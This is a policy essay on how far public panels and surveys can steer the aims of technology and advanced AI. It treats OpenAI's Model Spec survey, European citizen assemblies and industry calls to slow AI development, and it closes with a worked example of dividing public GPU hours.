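In an early company experiment in 2023, about 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic draft principles for one of its models. OpenAI later consulted a similar number of people but asked them to judge a model's possible answers rather than write principles.

These rules form the Model Spec, a document first published in 2024 that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company uses it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance, so changing the text can affect how models are trained. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader public input. Six months later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a first trial of the whole process, from collecting opinions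 to changing the rules.

OpenAI's researchers chose requests to a chatbot for which people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They prepared four answers to each. Three represented a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of the company's models at the time. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, took part. Each ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 requests and explained their choices.

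To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers had another AI model, which they called the Model Spec Ranker, read the rules and rank the same four answers. Where its ranking differed from the participants', the rules might need changing, or might only need clearer wording.

The researchers then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and checked whether the ranker agreed with participants more often when it used that wording. In the other, a researcher read the preferences and wrote the proposals, and a model checked them against the reasons participants had given. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would value a model that picked up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated version had missed this. But the automated version would be easier to expand, because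 one researcher cannot read the comments of a million people.

Finally, OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that the survey could not reveal. It adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. Public input was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority.

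On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed with it mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI took the overall figure as a sign that people largely agreed with its rules. However, OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on human preference data, which the company acknowledges probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the ranker had already learned about people's preferences rather than the content of the Model Spec.

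The trial also measured agreement with the rules, not changes in any model. OpenAI published the results before adding the new wording to the Model Spec, so it could not yet show that a model trained on the revised text behaved differently. The researchers did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

The survey method suits questions such as which of four answers about a conspiracy theory seems fairest. But participants compared answers to one request at a time and did not have to weigh one principle against another. OpenAI gives the example of someone who thinks a chatbot should write erotica but has not considered children's safety or emotional reliance. Members of a Danish lay panel would have had several days to raise such objections with one another.

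### Plans, pace and research aims

None of OpenAI's steps gave participants a say in what the company should develop. Participants ranked answers to requests that its researchers had chosen. OpenAI presents the work as part of its mission to ensure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The company asked how AI should behave on the way to that goal, but not whether to pursue AGI, how quickly, or which benefits should come first.

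The omission matters because the public panels gave a different answer from the one implied by the mission. The Belgian citizens wanted AI to help workers without replacing them. A company might build AGI that is perfectly polite, honest and fair but still replaces workers.

The Belgian and Swiss participants were free to criticise companies, and did so, but no company had to respond. Private-sector representatives, officials and civil society groups gave feedback when the Belgian panel presented its results in May 2024. The Swiss participants thought AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They mainly asked politicians to act faster, and did not propose that AI companies slow down.

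Companies have also joined discussions organised by others. Microsoft and the delivery company DoorDash took part in a forum on AI agents convened by Stanford University. Alice Siu of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says its discussions "will help ensure AI development remains aligned with societal values and expectations". That would require the companies to change what they develop in response. Learning what the public thinks of agents is a useful start, but a company could also use the information to increase acceptance of the agents it already plans to sell.

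Leaders of AI companies discussed the pace of development more openly in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly and spoke of "democratic coordination" on shared safety limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier". Both promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems similar to that of employees. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had also called on the US government to support an international slowdown.

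In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) argue that these promises are not enough because companies and governments fear that their rivals will carry on. They compare the situation to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in position, but each can leave to catch a hare. All of them would rather share the stag, but a hunter who does not trust the others will settle for the hare. Similarly, companies and countries might all prefer a safer, slower pace but race ahead because they do not trust one another.

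Landemore and Tang argue that the players need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe. Evaluators hired by AI companies could help with verification, but a rival government has little reason to trust their verdict when they apply limits the companies set. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

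This would give citizens a much larger question than any exercise so far. But the argument depends on everyone preferring a shared slowdown to winning. A government that valued a lead in AI above shared safety would keep racing even if it trusted its rivals completely. A global assembly might make racing politically harder, at least in democracies, but could not stop it. An assembly on pace might also spend all its time on how fast to develop AI and never discuss what the models are for.

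### The charge of participation without power

Critics of participation made their case long before AI. A French poster from May 1968 conjugated the verb "to participate" as "I participate, you participate", and so on, ending with "they profit". *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) quotes it as a warning to AI researchers. The paper also discusses Sherry Arnstein's ladder of participation, which runs from exploiting people to empowering them. Arnstein wrote that participation without redistributing power lets those in charge "claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit.

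Industry insiders make this complaint too. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, and Abeba Birhane did the research during an internship at DeepMind. They support participation in AI but warn that organisations can use people's input to pursue aims the organisations have already chosen. They also worry that companies or governments might treat participation as a substitute for democratic government and regulation.

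Much of this criticism applies to OpenAI's survey. The company began its account of the survey by saying that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, but its reviewers decided which changes to accept. It also listed greater legitimacy as a key goal, and the activists who disrupted the French nanotechnology debate had suspected their government of seeking the same thing.

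OpenAI has good reasons not to treat the survey as a binding vote. About 1,000 people who read English cannot represent the world's population, and their rankings could not show whether a permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a massive scale. The company also says that more consequential changes need further deliberation and expert advice. These reasons are weaker support for leaving the final decision to OpenAI, because an independent body could weigh the same risks if it had the necessary information.

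OpenAI gave outsiders some means of checking its work by releasing the survey data and describing how the process could go wrong. For example, people might not accept rules produced by automated steps they found hard to understand. Critics can search the data for preferences the company ignored, which makes the process more accountable, but they cannot make OpenAI change a rule.

Defenders of public panels usually say that the panels give people who rarely speak about technology time to learn and be heard. The Belgian organisers paid participants, arranged child care and provided hotel rooms for those who lived far away, and only three of the 60 dropped out. Petit and Oleart object that random selection leaves out unions, parties and campaign groups, which can keep pressing a demand after the panel ends, though they do not deny that participants may have found the experience meaningful. Leaving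 these groups out is a serious weakness in a one-off panel. But they also arrive with fixed positions, so an organiser who wants both fresh opinions and lasting pressure probably needs to involve them alongside the citizens.

Research on AI projects more generally suggests that participants seldom have much influence. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) summarises several earlier studies. One reviewed published projects and interviewed AI practitioners, and found that most participation came after developers had made the main design decisions. Another applied Arnstein's ladder to recent work and found that most projects informed or consulted people rather than making them partners or giving them control.

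*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 projects, shows that people take part most often when organisers define the problem, evaluate a system or oversee its use, and less often when developers build or train the model. People can most easily discuss what a system is for at the early stage of defining the problem. But Mushkani included only projects that documented some way for participants to influence decisions, and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work. The atlas therefore shows where participation happens in relatively serious projects, but it can't show how common real influence is across the industry.

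Participants can sometimes help build the models too. Elmqvist and colleagues describe a project in which people without formal training helped create the data, tests and systems for machine translation of more than 30 African languages. They could do this because translation models for a single language are fairly small, and because speakers know things about their language that an outside engineer does not.

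Elmqvist and colleagues doubt that communities could do the same with foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on. Training one can cost more than a billion dollars, which they think no community-based process can realistically overcome, so they focus on helping people adapt existing models to local needs. A school or a farm can benefit a good deal from this, but it has to start from a model whose makers have already decided what to develop.

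## What the cases have in common, and what is different about advanced AI

The table compares ten of the cases by who set the question, whether purposes were open to discussion, which decision changed, and what became of the institution or exercise.

| Case | Who set the question | Were purposes open? | Decision that changed | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, 1972–1995 | Mostly congressional committees | Seldom | Possibly a national licence for truck drivers | Congress closed it |
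| Danish Board's lay panels, from 1987 | The Board chose topics, and panels wrote their own questions | Yes, within the topic | Possibly the exclusion of animals from a research programme | The Board lost its state grant and became a foundation |
| British nanomedicine dialogue, 2008 | A research council | Yes, among six areas | Choice of two areas for about £15 million | Ended as planned |
| French nanotechnology debate, 2009–2010 | Ministries | Yes | None shown | Protesters halted much of it |
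| Review of the SPICE balloon trial, 2011 | Research councils | Partly | New duties for the researchers | The team cancelled the trial, mainly over a patent |
| NASA's asteroid forums, 2014 | NASA | Hardly | None shown | The mission never flew |
| German and Dutch studies of generative AI, 2023 | A parliamentary committee and a ministry | Mostly uses and effects | None shown | Both offices continue |
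| Belgian AI panel, 2024 | The foreign ministry | Yes, but critics say not whether to pursue AI | None found | Ended as planned |
| Swiss AI assembly, 2025 | A university centre | Yes | None yet | The organisers are still looking for ways to use the results |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | No | Wording of rules for its models | OpenAI decides whether to repeat it |

### Conditions that went with influence

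Only the nanomedicine dialogue clearly helped decide what research money was for, though the Danish panel of 1987 may have done so too. Comparing these two cases with the other eight makes some explanations more plausible than others, but two cases are too few to establish a rule.

In both cases, participants could say which uses of a technology they wanted and which they did not. An open mandate of this kind seems necessary, because NASA and OpenAI fixed the aim in advance and their participants could influence a method or a rule at most. But it is far from sufficient. The French, Belgian and Swiss organisers allowed some of the broadest discussions, yet they cannot point to any decision that changed as a result.

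In those three exercises, no decision maker was waiting for the answer. By contrast, the British research council had yet to write its call for proposals, and Danish members of Parliament had yet to vote. But a council that consults the public before it writes a call probably wants advice already, and this may explain the result better than the timing does.

Advice also has to come before other people have committed themselves. The nanomedicine participants gave their views while all six areas were still candidates. By the time the Danish panel met, researchers had already applied for grants under the government's original aims. This may be why any influence the panel had was to exclude something rather than to set a new aim. The Belgian panel first met after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act.

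In these cases, having defenders was associated more with an institution's survival than with its influence. OTA and the Danish Board had many admirers, but few of them had both a personal stake in the institution and a vote on its budget. A temporary panel has no budget to defend, but after it disbands, nobody remains to ask what happened to its advice. The nanomedicine dialogue partly avoided this problem because the council's own staff attended the workshops.

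Several cases do not fit. NASA received early results from the forums in time for its decision, but nobody has shown that they affected its choice. The research councils withheld money from the SPICE trial, but the review panel gave the researchers more work and did not change their aim. OTA's staff reviewers knew of several laws influenced by reports published about five years earlier. The mathematicians who protested in September 2026 had no mandate, but their protest may have prompted OpenAI's pledge to a mathematics foundation. Slow or informal influence is hard to trace, so the comparison probably favours exercises that ended shortly before a decision.

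### Who pays for AI

Companies make most of the spending decisions about AI, and they have no obligation to wait for public advice. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX at up to $828 billion, including data centres, chips and other AI infrastructure. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion. The four companies other than SpaceX are spending nearly three times as much as they did two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

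The US government requested $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). At their planned rate, the five companies would spend that much in about 30 hours.

The two figures measure different things, but correcting for the differences could not close a gap of almost 300 to one. Capital expenditure includes some buildings and equipment that have little to do with AI and leaves out most researchers' salaries. The government's figure is a request, though Congress largely preserved core research funding that year, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

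Researchers have moved to industry too. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) report that industry hired close to 70 per cent of new American PhDs in AI in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. They still think that about $3 billion a year in federal research money is "surely enough money to move the needle". This is plausible for neglected subjects, such as how people and AI systems can make good decisions together, but much less so for the aims of the largest models, whose developers do not need the money.

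Investors may narrow those aims further. In the third quarter of 2026, four of the five companies spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in, and Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that some are looking to borrow or raise more money. A company in that position needs customers who will pay soon, so it has reason to favour products for large employers over tools for small rural schools, whatever a citizen panel recommends.

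The British research council could influence nanomedicine with about £15 million because it was the country's lead public funder of nanotechnology. American agencies that fund AI research are not in a comparable position. For most decisions about advanced AI, an assessment body would therefore have to persuade companies that never asked for its advice, or persuade a government to change what those companies find profitable.

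### Speed and secrecy

OTA's reports took 26 months on average. A study of that length published in December 2026 would have begun in October 2024, nearly two years before AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. AI companies now release new models several times a year, so the analysts would have had to keep rewriting their account of what AI can do. Shorter studies are possible, as the German parliament's technology assessment office showed with its study of ChatGPT.

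Judgments about purpose usually stay relevant longer than facts about capability. The Belgian citizens' wish for AI that helps workers without replacing them still applies after a company releases a new model. But progress can undermine the factual basis of such a judgment. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that AI would often work better as a collaborator than as a replacement, partly because people could not trust it to act alone. They also doubted that AGI was close. Anyone who adopts their aim needs to recheck those premises with each generation of models.

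Secrecy makes the timing worse. The mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 came from an internal model, so mathematicians learned about its abilities only from documents the company chose to release. An assessor who can test only public models always describes an earlier stage of the technology. In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, developers can most easily change a model while it is still inside the company, before anyone else knows what there is to discuss.

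The access that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators should help with questions of risk, because evaluators can try to make a model do something dangerous. It would help less with questions of purpose, because even thorough testing wouldn't show which research projects the company turned down to develop the model, or how it plans to divide its chips next year. An assessment body would also need that information, and companies would have good commercial reasons to refuse.

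OTA faced a similar problem with missile defence, when officials accused it of exposing secrets. But OTA worked for the legislature that funded the programme, whereas no legislature votes on an AI company's research budget.

### Rivalry between states

Governments have their own aims for AI, often including beating other countries. In a memo on research spending for fiscal year 2027, the White House (2025) put "Unrivaled American Leadership" in critical and emerging technologies first. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) quotes the memo's warning that "our adversaries pursue whole-of-nation approaches". The National Science and Technology Council also wants federal AI research to help achieve "U.S. global dominance in AI".

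These documents set a purpose for advanced AI before any assessment has begun. An American body with an open mandate would have to ask whether dominance should come first, and its critics could accuse it of helping a rival, much as Jesse Helms treated OTA's doubts about a missile shield as an attack on the goal. Few politicians would want to defend it against that charge.

Concern about competitiveness has limited assessment before. Lin writes that a principal motive for the 1986 American framework on genetic engineering was to reduce uncertainties that might "stifle innovation" in a young industry. The result was a patchwork of existing laws on particular hazards, which helped head off calls for new legislation.

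Rivalry still leaves much to discuss, because a country can lead in many different things. The same American programme covers both AI for warfighting and research on AI that improves human decisions and empowers workers. A panel could accept national leadership as the overall aim and ask how much money each should receive. Recommending a slowdown would be harder, because many officials would think this made sense only if other countries slowed down too.

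An international body could avoid some of this suspicion. *Technology Assessment in a Globalized World* (Hennen, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes governing technology as an increasingly global challenge and includes a chapter on whether the UN's climate panel could be a model for assessing technology worldwide. The UN's scientific panel on AI has a similar role, but governments excluded military AI, where rivalry is strongest, from its mandate.

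Such mandates are worth debating early. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that governments often turn to existing institutions when something unexpected happens. If every institution working on AI can report only on risk, a government in a crisis will have none ready to advise it on which uses of AI to protect.

### Whether a general-purpose technology has a purpose

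Some people would object that advanced AI has no purpose for anyone to deliberate on. Users decide whether to apply a language model to contract law, homework or cancer research, much as they decide what to plug into an electric socket. Training that improves a model at one task can also improve it at others, so even its developers may not know what people will use it for. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the related argument that millions of decisions by businesses and entrepreneurs determine what a technology does to jobs.

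The best reply is an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, who imagine two AI tools for an airline that wants its aircraft mechanics to work reliably and cheaply. One uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide untrained workers through each repair, and its developers hope to eventually replace those workers with robots. The other advises trained mechanics on which tests to run, completes their paperwork and generates practice cases for them.

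Developers could build both tools on the same general-purpose model, and the airline would have the same goal with either. But a mechanic's skill would be worth much less with the first tool than with the second. The airline can choose only among the tools that somebody has decided to develop, so the outcome for mechanics does not depend on the airline's choice alone.

Developers of general-purpose models have aims as well. Acemoglu and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that measures its progress against this definition will probably give its researchers different tasks from one that measures how much its models help people work better.

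The objection still holds for the broadest questions. A panel asked what AI as a whole is for can offer little more than a long list or a slogan, such as the Swiss participants' "good servant, bad master". A panel can give a more useful answer about how to divide something scarce, such as computing time. An hour used for fusion research cannot also go to finding new medicines, even if scientists use the same model for both.

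### Whether anyone can steer innovation

Even if developers have aims, outsiders may be unable to improve on them. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) takes a middle position, assuming that competing companies and scientists are best placed to experiment with new methods but arguing that their collective direction can be systematically distorted. On this view, a government only has to correct the incentives that cause the distortion, and does not have to be good at inventing things or picking promising industries.

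Acemoglu and colleagues describe several such incentives in AI. Managers may automate a job to weaken a union, or to keep profits they would otherwise share with skilled workers, even if total productivity falls. Developers who have learned to sell automation to large companies have reason to keep doing so, and start-ups imitate them in the hope of attracting buyers. The economists also blame an "ideological vision" among AI researchers that treats AGI as the highest goal. They conclude that the market supplies too little "pro-worker AI", which they define as AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

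In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans finds a tension in this definition. Experts are paid well partly because their skills are scarce, so they may earn less if AI gives many more workers the same abilities. Teaching everyone to read has the same effect, and Gans has never heard anyone object to universal education on those grounds. He also thinks the effects of a technology are too hard to predict for governments to promote a favoured kind. He wants economists to start by identifying what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels.

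Gans's objection is stronger against the three economists' definition than against their whole argument, because they do identify market failures, if rather informally. The objection also exposes a conflict between ends. A tool that lets nurses do some of doctors' work could help nurses and patients while reducing doctors' incomes. Economists can estimate each effect, but their estimates will not settle whose interests should come first. A lay panel could reasonably discuss that question, with economists as witnesses.

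His point about prediction is harder to answer. The best reply is to steer gently and be ready to change course. David Autor recommended roughly this when he spoke of steering AI "modestly", according to an event summary from The Hamilton Project. Governments also cannot avoid steering, because any research budget favours some aims over others. The United States already steers its research towards national dominance, and nobody can predict the effects of that with much confidence either.

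The right direction may also change. Using a theoretical model in *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering at first becomes more valuable as technology reduces the value of labour, but becomes less valuable beyond a critical threshold. The best policy then shifts towards redistributing income, and any remaining steering focuses increasingly on human well-being and less on workers' productivity. An assessment body that recommended pro-worker AI would therefore have to revisit the subject regularly, even if nobody's values had changed.

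### How findings could take effect

A public body that cannot command AI companies can still inform government decisions. Five kinds of decision matter most, and only one of them has rules that are mainly about risk.

| Means | Does it exist for AI? | Stated or legal aim |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Yes, including $2.8 billion requested in the US for 2026 | National dominance, competitiveness and security |
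| Public computing power | Yes, in Britain and the US among others | Scientific and national priorities, with some capacity for safety work |
| Government purchasing | Large budgets exist, and economists propose using them to steer AI | Depends on the public service |
| Conditions on release or use | Yes, for example in the EU's AI Act | Mostly risk |
| Tax | Ordinary taxes apply, and citizen panels have proposed special levies | Mostly revenue |

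Research grants are the most familiar means. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest awarding prizes for the best results instead of setting detailed specifications, so that public money does not protect weak projects from competition. An assessment body could help choose the subject of a prize, much as the nanomedicine participants helped choose the subject of a funding call.

Public computing power is growing. The American programme has supported over 800 projects since 2024, according to the US National Science Foundation, which is now setting up a permanent operations centre. More than 25 private partners, including major technology companies, have contributed to the programme. Their help lets researchers do more, but it could also make officials reluctant to adopt priorities the partners dislike. The think tank interface, which studied public computing in Poland, argues that the question is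 no longer whether to build it but "for whom, in what form, and under what conditions".

Government purchasing involves much more money. American public insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion for health care in 2023, about two and a half times what the five technology companies plan for capital expenditure in 2026. Public money also covers 92 per cent of spending on American schools. If a panel found that patients wanted AI to give nurses more time with them, Medicare could pay for care by nurse practitioners who used suitable tools. Developers would then have a reason to supply such tools even if no regulator required it.

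There is some precedent for steering technology with financial incentives. Only about 10 per cent of American hospitals had electronic health records when Congress introduced payments and penalties to promote them in 2009, and Acemoglu and colleagues note that nearly all had them within a decade. But the technology already existed, and spreading an existing product is easier than changing what researchers try to invent.

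Conditions on release or use affect companies most directly, but they are the hardest to base on a finding about purpose. The EU's AI Act and the draft bill that AI companies' lobbyists circulated in the US Congress are both mainly about risk. If an assessment found that a model was safe but served no worthwhile end, regulators would probably have no grounds to act under either. Lin proposes requiring developers to post bonds for technologies with uncertain effects, which would also address risk. Lin also proposes national referenda on technologies, which could address purpose directly.

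Tax is the broadest instrument. American firms are taxed much more heavily when they hire people than when they invest in algorithms that automate work, and Acemoglu and colleagues would like the marginal rates to be equal. Equal rates would reduce the existing bias toward automation without requiring officials to judge individual products. A legislature would still have to decide whether protecting employment was worth the change, and an assessment could give it citizens' reasons for and against.

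### A worked example: dividing public computing hours

Public computing is probably the easiest place to meet all four conditions for influence, because officials already have to divide a fixed amount of computing time among competing projects. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered researchers and companies up to 8 million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, or about 900 GPUs running for a year. Ministers had already named priority areas in a strategy on AI for science, and the call listed six. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and officials made the final decision. Proposals had to fit a priority area, but the published rules included no step for judging which area should come first.

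Such aims are fairly easy to change. In another call for 8 million hours, UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, was especially interested in projects that served five government missions, including safer streets and clean energy. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* calls allocation a strategic question and promises "big bets over small wins". It also reserves capacity for the AI Security Institute, which studies risks, and for a unit that supports British AI companies.

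In a hypothetical assessment, the responsible department asks an independent office how to divide the next 8 million hours among aims, and lets the office add aims that are not on the official list.

| Step | Month | Borrowed from |
|---|---|---|
| Officials write down the split they would choose, give it to an auditor, and promise not to open the call until they have answered the report | 1 | SPICE, where the councils withheld the money |
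| A steering committee with opposing interests checks the background paper and list of experts | 1–2 | Danish conferences |
| Four analysts describe what each aim could achieve and where the aims conflict | 1–3 | OTA's *Critical Connections* |
| Sixty people, chosen by lottery, meet for three weekends, question experts, companies, unions and patient groups, and divide the hours | 3–5 | The Belgian panel, with groups that its critics found missing |
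| The panel publishes its split, reasons and disagreements, and officials reply before opening the call | 6 | Danish reports and the nanomedicine call |

Six months is realistic. OTA wrote its report on the Moon and Mars in about that time, and the Belgian panel held its three weekends between February and April. But the assessment would have to finish before the call opened, because in the real call only 38 days separated the closing date from the earliest project start.

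The cost is less certain, because most of the earlier cases include no separate price for a lay panel. In a staff review of OTA reports, most had cost between $300,000 and $600,000. That is about $700,000 to $1.4 million today, using the same adjustment as the current estimate for OTA's last budget. A shorter study should need less for analysts but more for participants' travel, hotels and child care, so the same range is a reasonable guess. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the study would cost 4 to 9 per cent as much as the computing time. One study could guide several calls, which would lower the share.

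The organisers could make the choice concrete by giving participants 100 tokens, each worth 80,000 hours. The result might look like this, with invented figures in millions of hours.

| Aim | Officials' sealed split | Split after the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI for scientific discovery | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Engineering biology | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Fusion energy | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Materials science | 1.2 | 1.2 |
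| Medical research | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Quantum technology | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Tools for teachers and care workers, added by the panel | 0 | 1.0 |

The sealed split would make the panel's influence much easier to judge than that of NASA's forums. In this example, 2 million hours, a quarter of the total, moved to different aims after officials had recorded their preference. The officials might have changed their minds for reasons other than the panel, so they should explain each change in their published reply.

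Participants could still make mistakes, such as giving hours to teaching tools that no good team wanted to develop, or cutting quantum research because it was harder to explain. The analysts could reduce this risk by estimating demand for each aim beforehand, and officials could reassign unused hours after the call. Reviewers would still choose the best projects within each aim, as scientists did after the nanomedicine dialogue.

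The effect on advanced AI as a whole would be small. The UK government expects public infrastructure to provide only a small share of the country's computing power. Sovereign AI, which runs the government's support for AI start-ups, reported in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that start-ups had requested more than 67 million GPU hours in three months. The 2 million hours moved in the example would meet about 3 per cent of that demand.

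A regular assessment might at least attract some defenders. Medical researchers and teachers who received computing time would have a reason to support the office when its budget came up for a vote, though quantum physicists would have about as strong a reason to oppose it.
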